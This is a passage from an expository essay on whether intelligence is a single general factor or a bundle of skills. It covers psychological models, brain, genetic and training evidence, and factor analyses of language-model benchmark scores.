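Tests that draw on 81%, 64% and 49% of the pool of elements would correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the same as tests A, B and C in the earlier example of factor analysis. A single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 explained those correlations perfectly. Each loading is the square root of the fraction of elements the test uses, so a fourth test that drew on 36% of the pool would fit as well, with a loading of 0.6.

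When ten tests each draw on half the pool, the first principal component accounts for 55% of the variance, well within the range for real tests. This single factor appears even though almost no elements are common to all ten tests. Each element has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing in all of them, so a pool of 1,000 would contain only about one that does.

This works reliably only if the pool is large. With 1,000 elements, the number shared by two tests that each use half of them is rarely far from 250, and the correlation usually falls between 0.48 and 0.52. With 12 elements, two tests that each use six might easily share two or four, giving correlations of 0.33 or 0.67.

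Johnson's finding also fits Thomson's model. When a battery contains many tests, most elements contribute to several of them, so the total score is a good estimate of the whole pool. If each test used half the elements, the total scores of two ten-test batteries would correlate at about 0.91, and those of two 40-test batteries at about 0.98. Near-identical general factors from different batteries are therefore not evidence for a single cause.

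Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson only divided g into smaller parts. Any element in Thomson's model can contribute to any test, so each one is already a small general ability, and the model assumes what it was meant to explain. Tredoux also points out that the steps in complex problems depend on one another, so having more elements would not help much without something to coordinate them, which Thomson's model lacks.

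Tredoux is right that an element used by half of all tests is fairly general. But if g is a sum of 1,000 independent elements, no single change can raise it much, because improving one element would add only a tiny amount to scores on about half the tests. This is close to Hanson's view that intelligence is average performance over many modules. Still, if practice on one test improved all 500 of its elements equally, another test would gain half as much, because it shares half of them. If practice improved only a few elements specific to that kind of task, other kinds of test would gain almost nothing.

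A more damaging problem is that random sampling does not explain why verbal tests correlate more strongly with one another than with spatial tests. Conway and colleagues also criticise Thomson for never identifying the elements with actual mental processes.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Han van der Maas and his colleagues borrowed their explanation from ecology, where species can help one another to thrive. In *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), they suggested that abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others to develop. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her to work out what new words mean. They call this mutualism and describe it with an equation:

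dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the present level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j boosts the growth of ability i. Without these boosts, each ability would follow an S-shaped curve up to its limit. The boosts raise the level at which growth stops to xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

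If two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, help each other with a strength of 0.15, a child with a limit of 100 for both will reach about 118 in each. A second child with a limit of 120 for vocabulary and 100 for reasoning will reach about 138 in vocabulary and 121 in reasoning, so her reasoning ends up slightly better than the first child's although its limit was the same. If the two limits are equally variable and unrelated across a large population, the final abilities will correlate at 0.29.

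With more abilities, even weaker links are enough. If ten abilities all help one another equally, a link strength of 0.06 produces correlations of 0.3. Raising one ability by 10 points would then raise each of the other nine by only about 1 point, though those nine gains together would about equal the original one. So mutualism implies some transfer, but much less to any single ability than one might expect from the correlations.

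Some direct evidence supports mutualism. Rogier Kievit and his colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Their paper, *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, reports that people who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and that better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted the results better than a general factor did. But the study was observational, so something the researchers did not measure, such as a stimulating home, might have contributed to the gains.

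In *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, the psychologist Gilles Gignac (2014) set out to test the two theories against each other. He reasoned that if abilities become correlated because growth in one promotes growth in others, the correlations should be weak in small children and grow stronger. He found that the strength of g was stable from about age three. Van der Maas and colleagues dispute that mutualism requires the correlations to strengthen with age.

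### Tests that share a bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they think that test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, and that no single process is necessary for every item on every test. Unlike him, they identify the most important shared processes as those of executive attention, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing an obvious but wrong response. Many different tests draw on these processes, while verbal or spatial processes are used only in tests of that type. This would explain why verbal tests correlate most strongly with other verbal tests.

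In their model, a person must succeed in every domain that an item involves, so the chances multiply. Someone with a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the attention it demands has a 45% chance of solving it. Perfect spatial ability would raise the chance of solving it only to 50%, while a 90% chance of managing the attention would raise it to 81%. Weak attention therefore limits performance on many tests at once, even in people with excellent specific skills.

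Conway and colleagues conclude that g is a result of the correlations among test scores rather than their cause. They admit that researchers have not settled which attention processes there are or how they relate. If there are only a few, improving them would help with most tasks, so the theory is closer to the unitary view than Conway and colleagues' rejection of general ability suggests.

| Explanation | What g is | Effect of improving one part |
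|---|---|---|
| Single cause (Spearman, Jensen) | The cause of good performance | Raising the cause raises every ability |
| Sampling (Thomson) | A total of many small elements | A tiny gain on the tests that use the element |
| Mutualism (van der Maas and colleagues) | A by-product of abilities helping one another develop | A large gain in that ability and small gains in others |
| Process overlap (Kovacs and Conway) | A by-product of shared attention processes | A wide gain from better attention, a narrow one from a better specific process |

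Test correlations alone cannot distinguish between these accounts. *Measuring mental capacity* compares Thomson's model with Spearman's and concludes that the two are "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply radically different things about the brain. Van der Maas and colleagues show that mutualism with equal links between all abilities gives exactly the same correlations as one factor with equal loadings. They also think several explanations could be true together. Tests probably share processes, abilities probably help one another, and working memory may have more influence than most.

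### Evidence from brains

If g depends on one part of the brain, damage there should lower performance on every test. In *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) studied 473 people with damage to specific brain areas, who had each completed at least 66% of a set of 23 tests. They separated each person's results into g and specific abilities such as language, memory and visuospatial skill, then looked for areas where damage was associated with low scores.

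Low g was associated with damage around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes on the left side, and to the white matter that connects regions of the left hemisphere. It was also associated with widespread disconnection, especially between the frontal and temporal lobes and between the temporal and parietal lobes. With g removed from the scores, the specific abilities had more clearly separate locations. Many of the tests used words, which may partly explain why the left hemisphere mattered so much.

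Earlier studies pointed to somewhat different parts of the brain. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* lists findings that link general performance to the left frontal pole, to left frontal and parietal regions, and to white matter near the left temporo-parietal junction. Together, these results suggest that g depends more on communication between regions than on any single region.

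Studies of healthy people are consistent with this. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* reports that people with higher g tend to have stronger and more efficient connections across the whole brain. *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies* examines how closely brain activity follows the physical connections. The whole-brain average of this measure was related to intelligence during only one of the tasks people did in the scanner, but the pattern across separate regions predicted intelligence scores during every task except a motor one.

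Defenders of a single cause can say that the cause is efficient communication. Supporters of process overlap can answer that attention depends on long-range connections, so cutting them would lower scores on many tests without damaging any general ability. The separate locations for language, memory and spatial skill do count against the simplest version of Thomson's model, in which every test draws on a random sample from one pool.

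### Evidence from genes

When studies of all ages are combined, genetic differences account for about half of the differences in intelligence scores. Deary and colleagues describe an analysis of seven tests in which a general genetic factor, representing genetic influences shared across the tests, accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic influence on each test. The share ranged from 9% to 95% depending on the test.

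Procopio and colleagues combined data on those seven tests, most of them non-verbal, with data on five tests of reading and language. The general genetic factor accounted for 47% of the genetic influence, and the other 53% was specific to individual tests. Loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.26 for reaction time to 0.92 for verbal and numerical reasoning. Genetic influences overlapped more within each group of tests than between the two groups, with average correlations of 0.84 among the language tests, 0.59 among the other seven, and 0.32 between the groups.

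A single general factor also fits some genetic data badly. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* analysed 12 tests from UK Biobank, a database of about half a million British adults. A single-factor model scored 0.71 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.9. A model with three correlated factors scored 0.96. If genes affected test scores only by raising or lowering one quantity, the single-factor model should have fit much better. Because the three factors are correlated, the result is still compatible with a hierarchy that has g at the top.

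The shared half of the genetic influence does not prove a common cause either. Under Thomson's model, a variant that strengthens one element affects every test that uses it. Under mutualism, a variant that raises the limit of one ability also improves the others slightly, because a better vocabulary, for example, helps reasoning develop. In both cases geneticists would find variants that affect many tests, even though no gene acts on a general ability.

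### Weaker correlations among high scorers

In 1927 Spearman suggested that g matters less among more able people. He had data on children whom researchers then classed as "normal" or "defective", and test scores correlated more strongly in the less able group. He compared this to a steam engine, which does not go twice as fast on twice as much coal.

*Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009) found consistent support, in 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101, for the idea that abilities are less closely connected among high scorers. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (Breit et al., 2025) found the same pattern at every age in 4,129 Germans, and it was strongest among young adults. The effect rises sharply from the middle teens to the late twenties, according to *Why a single IQ score may not capture your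 true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026).

Not every study finds Spearman's law of diminishing returns (SLODR). *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* notes that a meta-analysis supported the law overall, but only slightly more than half of the individual studies did. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* found little support for it in that age group. Badly chosen tests can also create the effect. If a test is too easy for the best performers, nearly all of them get close to full marks, and their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with other scores.

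If the effect is real, process overlap could naturally explain it. Weak attention limits performance on most tests, so the scores of people who have it rise and fall together. When attention is strong, it no longer limits performance, and the remaining differences come from specific skills. Spearman's analogy of mental energy also fits, since extra energy might bring less and less benefit. The basic one-factor model does not fit, because it gives each test the same loading at every level of ability.

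Breit and his colleagues also found that the connections between abilities change with age. They weakened from early childhood until the first years of school, strengthened from about age eight into early adulthood, and weakened again from the thirties to about sixty. If abilities help one another develop, as mutualism holds, we would expect the long period of strengthening, but the weakening in small children is harder to explain that way.

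These findings matter for Chalmers's argument, which depends on abilities staying connected as one of them rises far beyond the human level. Within the human range, the connection seems to weaken at higher levels of ability. This is only weak evidence about levels far above the human range or about minds with a different design, but it doesn't support the assumption that the correlations among ordinary people would continue indefinitely.

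### Why g does not explain the intelligence of the species

Factor analysis sets the average score on every test to 0, so it describes only how people differ from the average. It leaves out the average level of ability itself, which is what separates humans from chimpanzees. A human of average ability has a g of 0 and can still learn to read, follow a legal argument and plan a journey. Whatever makes this possible may be nearly the same in everyone, and a trait that does not vary cannot produce correlations between test scores.

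Yudkowsky's pigeon example applies here. Whatever makes some pigeons fly faster than others need not be what keeps them all in the air. Van der Maas and colleagues similarly argue that the amount of practice may explain why some people play chess better than others without explaining how anyone chooses a move.

A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a mind made of many separate parts. If the same childhood illness damaged a thousand independent mechanisms, the people who had avoided it would do better at everything, and g would be large. A single general mechanism could also produce a weak general factor. If everyone had an equally good general learning mechanism but practised different things, their skills would be weakly correlated and g would be small.

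The presence of a general factor in a species tells us little about its level of ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence for a general factor in mice. Some mice do better than others across a range of tasks, but no mouse can do arithmetic. Yudkowsky's preference for comparing species rather than test scores is therefore reasonable, even to someone who doubts the conclusions he draws from it.

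## Attempts to raise human intelligence

If one capacity lies behind people's test scores, strengthening it should raise their scores on tests they never practised. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share features, a position much closer to the bundle view.

Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to those practiced near transfer, and improvement on dissimilar tasks far transfer. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues) illustrates the difference with school subjects. Learning analytic geometry should help with calculus, because the two overlap, but learning Latin sentence structure should not. Near transfer is compatible with intelligence being either one capacity or a bundle of skills. Far transfer would be evidence that practice can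 raise something general.

### Training working memory

Working memory seemed promising to train because people who can hold more in mind tend to reason better. In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported that this training raised fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. About 70 young adults took part. Those who trained watched a square change position while listening to a series of letters, and responded whenever the position or the letter matched the one a set number of steps earlier. This exercise, called dual n-back, got harder as they improved.

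*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes an experiment in which four groups trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, each with a comparison group that did no training. Most participants took a test of completing visual patterns before and after this period. Whether someone had trained explained 7% of the variance in scores on the second test, and those who trained for longer gained more.

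But people who have just spent weeks on a demanding program may try harder on the second test, or expect to do better. Later researchers dealt with this by using active control groups, which spend the same time on a different demanding activity. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* compared a group that did 20 sessions of dual n-back with a group that did 20 sessions of an attention-tracking task and a group that had no training. Both trained groups became much better at their own task and kept the gains for at least six months. Neither improved more than the untrained group on tests of fluid intelligence, speed, reading or even other kinds of working memory.

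Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 such comparisons in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (2016). Training improved scores on other working-memory tests, but trained participants showed no convincing gains in reasoning, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic over groups that had done another activity. Studies with larger gains in working memory didn't show larger gains in those other abilities, though they should have if better memory improved reasoning.

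Adults did gain slightly on nonverbal tests, by 0.10 standard deviations. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* gives two reasons to doubt even that gain. The five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group, and in four of them the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose.

Sala and colleagues went a step further and combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, covering 21,968 people in all. Their averages for working-memory training, in standard deviations, depend heavily on which studies they count and on whether they correct for publication bias, the tendency of studies with positive results to get published:

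| Studies included | Other memory tasks | Dissimilar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Active control groups only, corrected | 0.19 | 0.01 |

In the stricter comparisons, the training improves performance on similar tasks (near transfer) but not on dissimilar ones (far transfer). Sala and colleagues found the same for video games, music lessons and games that combine mental and physical exercise. Chess also showed no far transfer, but only three of the chess studies had an active control group.

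Some researchers are more optimistic. Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence* describes two meta-analyses that found small to medium gains in fluid intelligence. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme replied that the meta-analyses left out relevant studies, ignored differences between the groups before training, and didn't separate active from passive controls. A group of 48 researchers has argued that training programs differ and should be judged separately. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, answer that far-transfer results vary between programs no more than would be expected by chance, so the average is unlikely to hide a program that works. Longer training doesn't seem to help either. *Training Working Memory for Two Years* describes a study in which two years of practice improved working memory but not fluid or crystallised intelligence.

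It is less clear that any of this training increased working memory capacity. In an experiment around 1980, a student practised until he could repeat about 80 digits after hearing them once, mainly by treating groups of digits as running times. He could still repeat only about six letters. Sala and colleagues think that people who train on memory tasks probably also learn strategies for that class of task. If so, the experiments don't test what would happen to reasoning if working memory itself improved. Someone who believes in a single capacity could compare it to height, which is a single trait that helps in many sports but doesn't increase with practice.

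### What a year of school adds

School lasts for thousands of hours, far longer than any course of memory training. People who spend more years in education also score higher on intelligence tests, but part of the reason is that able pupils stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from studies of 615,812 people that used three ways around this problem. On the usual IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, an extra year brought these average gains:

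| People compared | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Those with similar earlier scores but different amounts of education | 1.2 points |
| Those affected and unaffected by a change in compulsory schooling | 2.1 points |
| Children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 points |

Norway added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different municipalities. Researchers could therefore compare young men of similar ages who had to stay in school for different lengths of time. Each extra year raised their scores on the army's intelligence test by about 3.7 points.

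The largest average gain, 5.2 points, comes from children aged about ten, and no study had checked whether their gains lasted into adulthood. The smallest average may be too high, according to *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*. Two children can get the same score at eleven because the abler one had a bad day. The abler child is more likely to stay in education and also to score higher later, even if the extra schooling doesn't raise intelligence. The evidence from reforms avoids this problem, and the gains it shows were still present in old age.

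Schooling improved scores on reasoning tests as well as tests of knowledge. It may have raised g, or it may have improved many separate skills, since schools teach many different things. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell which explanation was right, because most of the studies reported results for individual tests.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied this question in 1,091 people in Scotland. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and they took ten varied tests at about 70. The researchers compared three models. In the first, schooling raised g, and through it every score. In the second, schooling raised g and also affected some tests separately. In the third, schooling affected only particular tests.

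The third model fitted best. In it, schooling was related to seven of the ten scores, most strongly to memory for a story. It was not related to the other three, which came from tests of holding digits, letters or positions in mind, an ability that several theories place close to the centre of g. If the model is right, schooling raises IQ much as Hanson's government raises national productivity, by improving many things separately.

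The evidence for that conclusion is moderate. All three models fitted the data well, and the first two each showed a small link between schooling and g. A general benefit could also have faded in the half-century between leaving school and taking the later tests. Because participants took the first test at age 11, the study could not measure the gains from learning to read and count, which Ritchie and colleagues suggest might be more general.

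### Rising and falling scores across generations

Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports a rise of about three points a decade for whole tests, three to four for fluid intelligence and two for crystallised intelligence. Over fifty years, three points a decade adds up to one standard deviation.

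If g had caused the rise in test scores, scores on a test with a g loading of 0.8 should have risen twice as much as scores on one with a loading of 0.4. Across many tests, the correlation between loadings and gains would then be close to 1. In *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier combined data on 16,663 people and found a correlation of −0.38, meaning that scores tended to rise less on tests with higher loadings.

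This doesn't prove that g stayed the same. Larger, specific gains on tests with low loadings could hide a small rise in g. Pattern-completion tests are also an exception, because they usually have high loadings and showed some of the largest gains.

Norway provides a more direct check, because its armed forces have given conscripts the same three tests since 1954. Scores rose for decades and then fell. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg analysed the results of more than 730,000 men and found that those born in 1991 scored five points lower than those born in 1975, according to the World Economic Forum's *IQs are falling* (2018). In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*, they attribute both the rise and the fall to environmental causes, which they couldn't identify.

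*Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) looked at the three tests separately. Most of the rise up to 1993 came from better scores at completing patterns of figures, and most of the later fall came from worse scores on the word and mathematics tests. If a single capacity had risen and then declined, the three scores should have risen and fallen together. Nordmo and colleagues conclude that changes in specific abilities and in how the tests worked explain the trends better than changes in g.

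Results from other countries are just as uneven. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) found that Austrian scores rose on every part of a test between 2005 and 2018, by 0.21 to 0.91 standard deviations. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found that German students' scores for reasoning with figures fell over that decade. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect* draws on more than 3,000 score changes since 1909 and finds yearly trends from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. It also notes that many tests did not measure quite the same thing in different decades.

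Within each generation, people who are good at completing patterns also tend to have large vocabularies, but pattern scores rose much faster than vocabulary scores over the century. A correlation among people alive at the same time therefore does not guarantee the lasting connection that Chalmers's argument depends on.

### Early health, and changes to the brain itself

Memory training may be too weak an intervention to raise intelligence. Nineteen sessions of 25 minutes come to about eight hours, while a 20-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours. Children's brains are more adaptable, and Sala and colleagues found more near transfer in children than in adults, about 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.17. But far transfer was about 0.01 in both groups, so being young was not enough to make the gains spread to dissimilar tasks.

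Health and nutrition early in life can have broader effects. The thyroid needs iodine to make hormones that guide brain development, and a severe shortage during pregnancy can leave a child with a lasting intellectual disability. Iodised salt prevents this. Andrzejewski and colleagues list schooling, better nutrition around birth and better medical care among the most common explanations for the Flynn effect. But if nutrition were the main cause, one might expect the gains to have been more even across skills.

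The broad harm from an iodine shortage and the broad benefit of preventing it are both compatible with either view of intelligence, as with the childhood illness in the earlier example. Once people have enough iodine, food and medical care, it is hard to find another improvement with such wide effects. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* offers this difficulty as a possible reason why IQ scores have stopped rising in some countries.

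Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition", but all the people they studied had brains of the same basic design. Practice can change what a brain has learned but not triple its neurons or replace the rules by which their connections strengthen. The developers of an AI system can enlarge its network, change its architecture or learning method, and retrain it from scratch. These changes are more like the evolution of the human brain than like memory exercises, so the failure of those exercises is little reason to expect the changes to have narrow effects.

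The human evidence is more relevant when developers train an existing model further on particular tasks, such as writing code. It gives them a reason to test the model on unfamiliar kinds of work before assuming that it has become more capable in general. But a model's training differs greatly in scale from a person's eight hours of practice, and it can adjust every connection in the model's network. Researchers therefore have to test models directly to learn how far a model's gains spread.

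## The common factor in language-model benchmark scores

Researchers have run hundreds of AI models on the same benchmarks, and scores on different benchmarks nearly always correlate positively, usually more strongly than human test scores do. These correlations are much harder to explain than to measure. Developers release better models every year, and if models improved at many skills for unrelated reasons, their scores would correlate much as they would if one shared ability were growing.

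### The first factor analyses

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of tests from researchers at Stanford University. The models, GPT-3 and its contemporaries, are now long out of date. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, compared with about 0.30 between two tests given to people.

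Burnell and colleagues identified three factors rather than a single ability, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together, the factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Instruction tuning, an extra stage of training in following users' requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). A single capacity would not produce that combination. However, instruction tuning deliberately moves a model away from predicting ordinary text, so some loss in language modelling is unsurprising.

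The three factors also correlated with one another, so we can calculate their loadings on a general factor as we did for tests A, B and C. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. The resulting loadings are almost exactly 1 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. On these estimates, comprehension is practically the same as the general factor, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in reasoning and a fifth in language modelling. The estimates are rough because there were only 29 models, and the three-factor model fell well short of the usual standards of fit.

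Also in 2023, David Ilić claimed in a preprint that a single factor accounted for 85% of the differences between models. He revised the work the following year with Gilles Gignac, the psychologist who had tested mutualism against the theory of a general factor. Kearns (2025) summarises the revised study in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They tried to sort the tests into categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the scores supported only one narrower factor, which combined subject knowledge with reading and writing.

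Ilić and Gignac suggested that "achievement" might describe the general factor better than "intelligence". According to Krakauer, they likened it to crystallised intelligence and found little evidence of fluid intelligence. A pupil can pass an exam by studying the material, and language models have processed far more material than any person could read. A strong general factor may therefore reflect how much a model has learned rather than how well it would cope with something new.

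### Eight skills or one factor

Later studies used more models and reached results that look contradictory. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge, and social and ethical judgement. Some benchmarks that look alike, such as two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, fell under different factors, while summarising news articles shared a factor with answering questions in a conversation. When Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models and repeated the analysis, they found the same eight factors.

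These factors are compatible with a strong general factor, because the analyst chooses the axes. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and gives each one, as far as possible, a few high loadings and many low ones. Thurstone preferred axes of this kind for human abilities, and they can hide a general factor.

Suppose that two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.73, as do two coding benchmarks, and that each mathematics benchmark correlates with each coding benchmark at 0.55. These correlations can be described by a general factor with a loading of 0.8 on all four benchmarks, plus a second factor with loadings of 0.3 on mathematics and −0.3 on coding. The two mathematics benchmarks then correlate at 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73, and a mathematics benchmark correlates with a coding one at 0.8² − 0.3² = 0.55. Rotating the factor axes by 45 degrees gives a mathematics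 factor, with loadings of 0.78 on mathematics and 0.35 on coding, and a coding factor with these loadings reversed. This second description reproduces the same correlations without a general factor.

The number of factors also depends partly on which rule researchers use to select them. Maimon and colleagues relied in part on a rule that keeps every factor that explains more variance than a single benchmark does, but this rule tends to keep too many. Parallel analysis, a stricter check, keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same size.

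In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied this check to 156 models and 10 benchmarks covering science, mathematics, coding, following instructions and using tools. Only one factor passed, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

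The eight factors offer some evidence for the bundle view. Only one factor's scores, those for truthful instruction-following, rose clearly with model size, and mostly because of a single model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Maimon and colleagues attribute the best scores on the other seven to training data that suited the skill. For instance, the relatively small Phi-4, whose developers had trained it on artificial, textbook-like reasoning, led in exact calculation and faithful summarising. But Maimon and colleagues worked out these explanations after seeing which models did well, and the open models in their sample covered a fairly narrow range of sizes.

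### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If one factor describes most of the differences between models, it makes sense to give each model a single score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A simple average would be misleading because nobody runs every model on every benchmark, and a model with scores only on hard benchmarks would look weak. The index avoids this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks together with the capability of the models. It uses a curve from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who had answered different questions:

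predicted score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fitting procedure adjusts these numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so a model's capability value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values.

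For example, suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 2, and s is 1 for both. A model with a capability of 0 should score 50% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88% and 50%. If researchers tested the weaker model only on the easier benchmark and the stronger model only on the harder one, both would score 50%. The index would still rank them correctly if enough other models had scores on both benchmarks.

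The formula gives each model only one capability, so the index produces a single number even if the models differ in several ways. The index can be tested by checking whether that number predicts the individual benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a version built from 39 benchmarks and reports that its predictions match the actual scores very well.

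Epoch AI has also calculated rank correlations, which compare how two benchmarks rank the models and ignore the size of the gaps between scores. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

That small difference matters because of a principle Kearns takes from psychology. Two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a history test. Otherwise there is little reason to think the two measure a distinct mathematical ability. By that standard, Epoch AI's correlations give only modest support for separate abilities in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

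But Epoch AI warns that the correlations depend heavily on which models have scores. The research group METR measures how long a task an AI can complete, and it has tested models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

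### Release dates, model size and training data

Release dates alone can create a large common factor. Suppose that every AI company has one team working on coding and another on medicine, and that each team raises its scores by 10 points a year without helping the other. Each model's score in each subject also varies randomly around the trend by about 8 points. The coding and medicine scores would then correlate at about 0.12 among models from a single year, but at about 0.76 among models spread evenly over five years.

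With ten such subjects, the first principal component would account for about 20% of the variance in the one-year sample and 79% in the five-year sample. The 79% is higher than the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found, although no ability connects the ten subjects. A first component that accounts for a large share of the variance is therefore not enough to show that models have a common ability.

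The common factor in benchmark scores is also weak evidence that intelligence is closer to a single capacity in AI models than in people. Most human studies compare people of similar ages or adjust for age. A sample that runs from the weak models of 2019 to the best of 2025 is more like one that includes both toddlers and adults, in which almost any two mental tests would correlate strongly.

Krakauer estimated how much of the common factor in real scores comes from release dates. He collected published results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores.

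He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The lines accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. In what remained, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77% of the variance. Removing the time trend therefore removes only a small part of the common factor in these scores. But a straight line can't follow progress that speeds up or slows down, so some of the effect of time probably remained. Companies also release large and small models around the same time, and the large ones tend to score higher on everything.

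Kearns examined model size in a much larger sample of 4,395 open models, which anyone can download. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and reasoning problems that range from detecting sarcasm to working out what shape a piece of drawing code would produce. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by the model's number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network.

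The remaining correlation is substantial, but Kearns argues that the largest factor in such studies is mainly a proxy for model size. In a standard factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Kearns then built a statistical model that included the number of parameters and allowed for the S-shaped curve along which scores usually rise. In that model, two factors replaced the large one, accounting for 41% and 36%.

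However, Kearns also ran the S-shaped version without the number of parameters, and the two largest factors had almost the same shares, 41% and 37%. Adjusting the scores for the shape of the curve therefore seems to have split the large factor, and adding the number of parameters made little difference. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so they could still share a general factor, as human verbal and spatial abilities do.

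Another of Kearns's experiments suggests that scores on different tasks depend on shared factors besides model size. Kearns left out each task in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used these estimates to predict the best fifth of scores on the missing task. The predictions were better than those from size alone for all 19 tasks. The average squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's own method and 3.56 with size alone. Models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of their training text and in any further training, and these differences evidently affect many tasks together.

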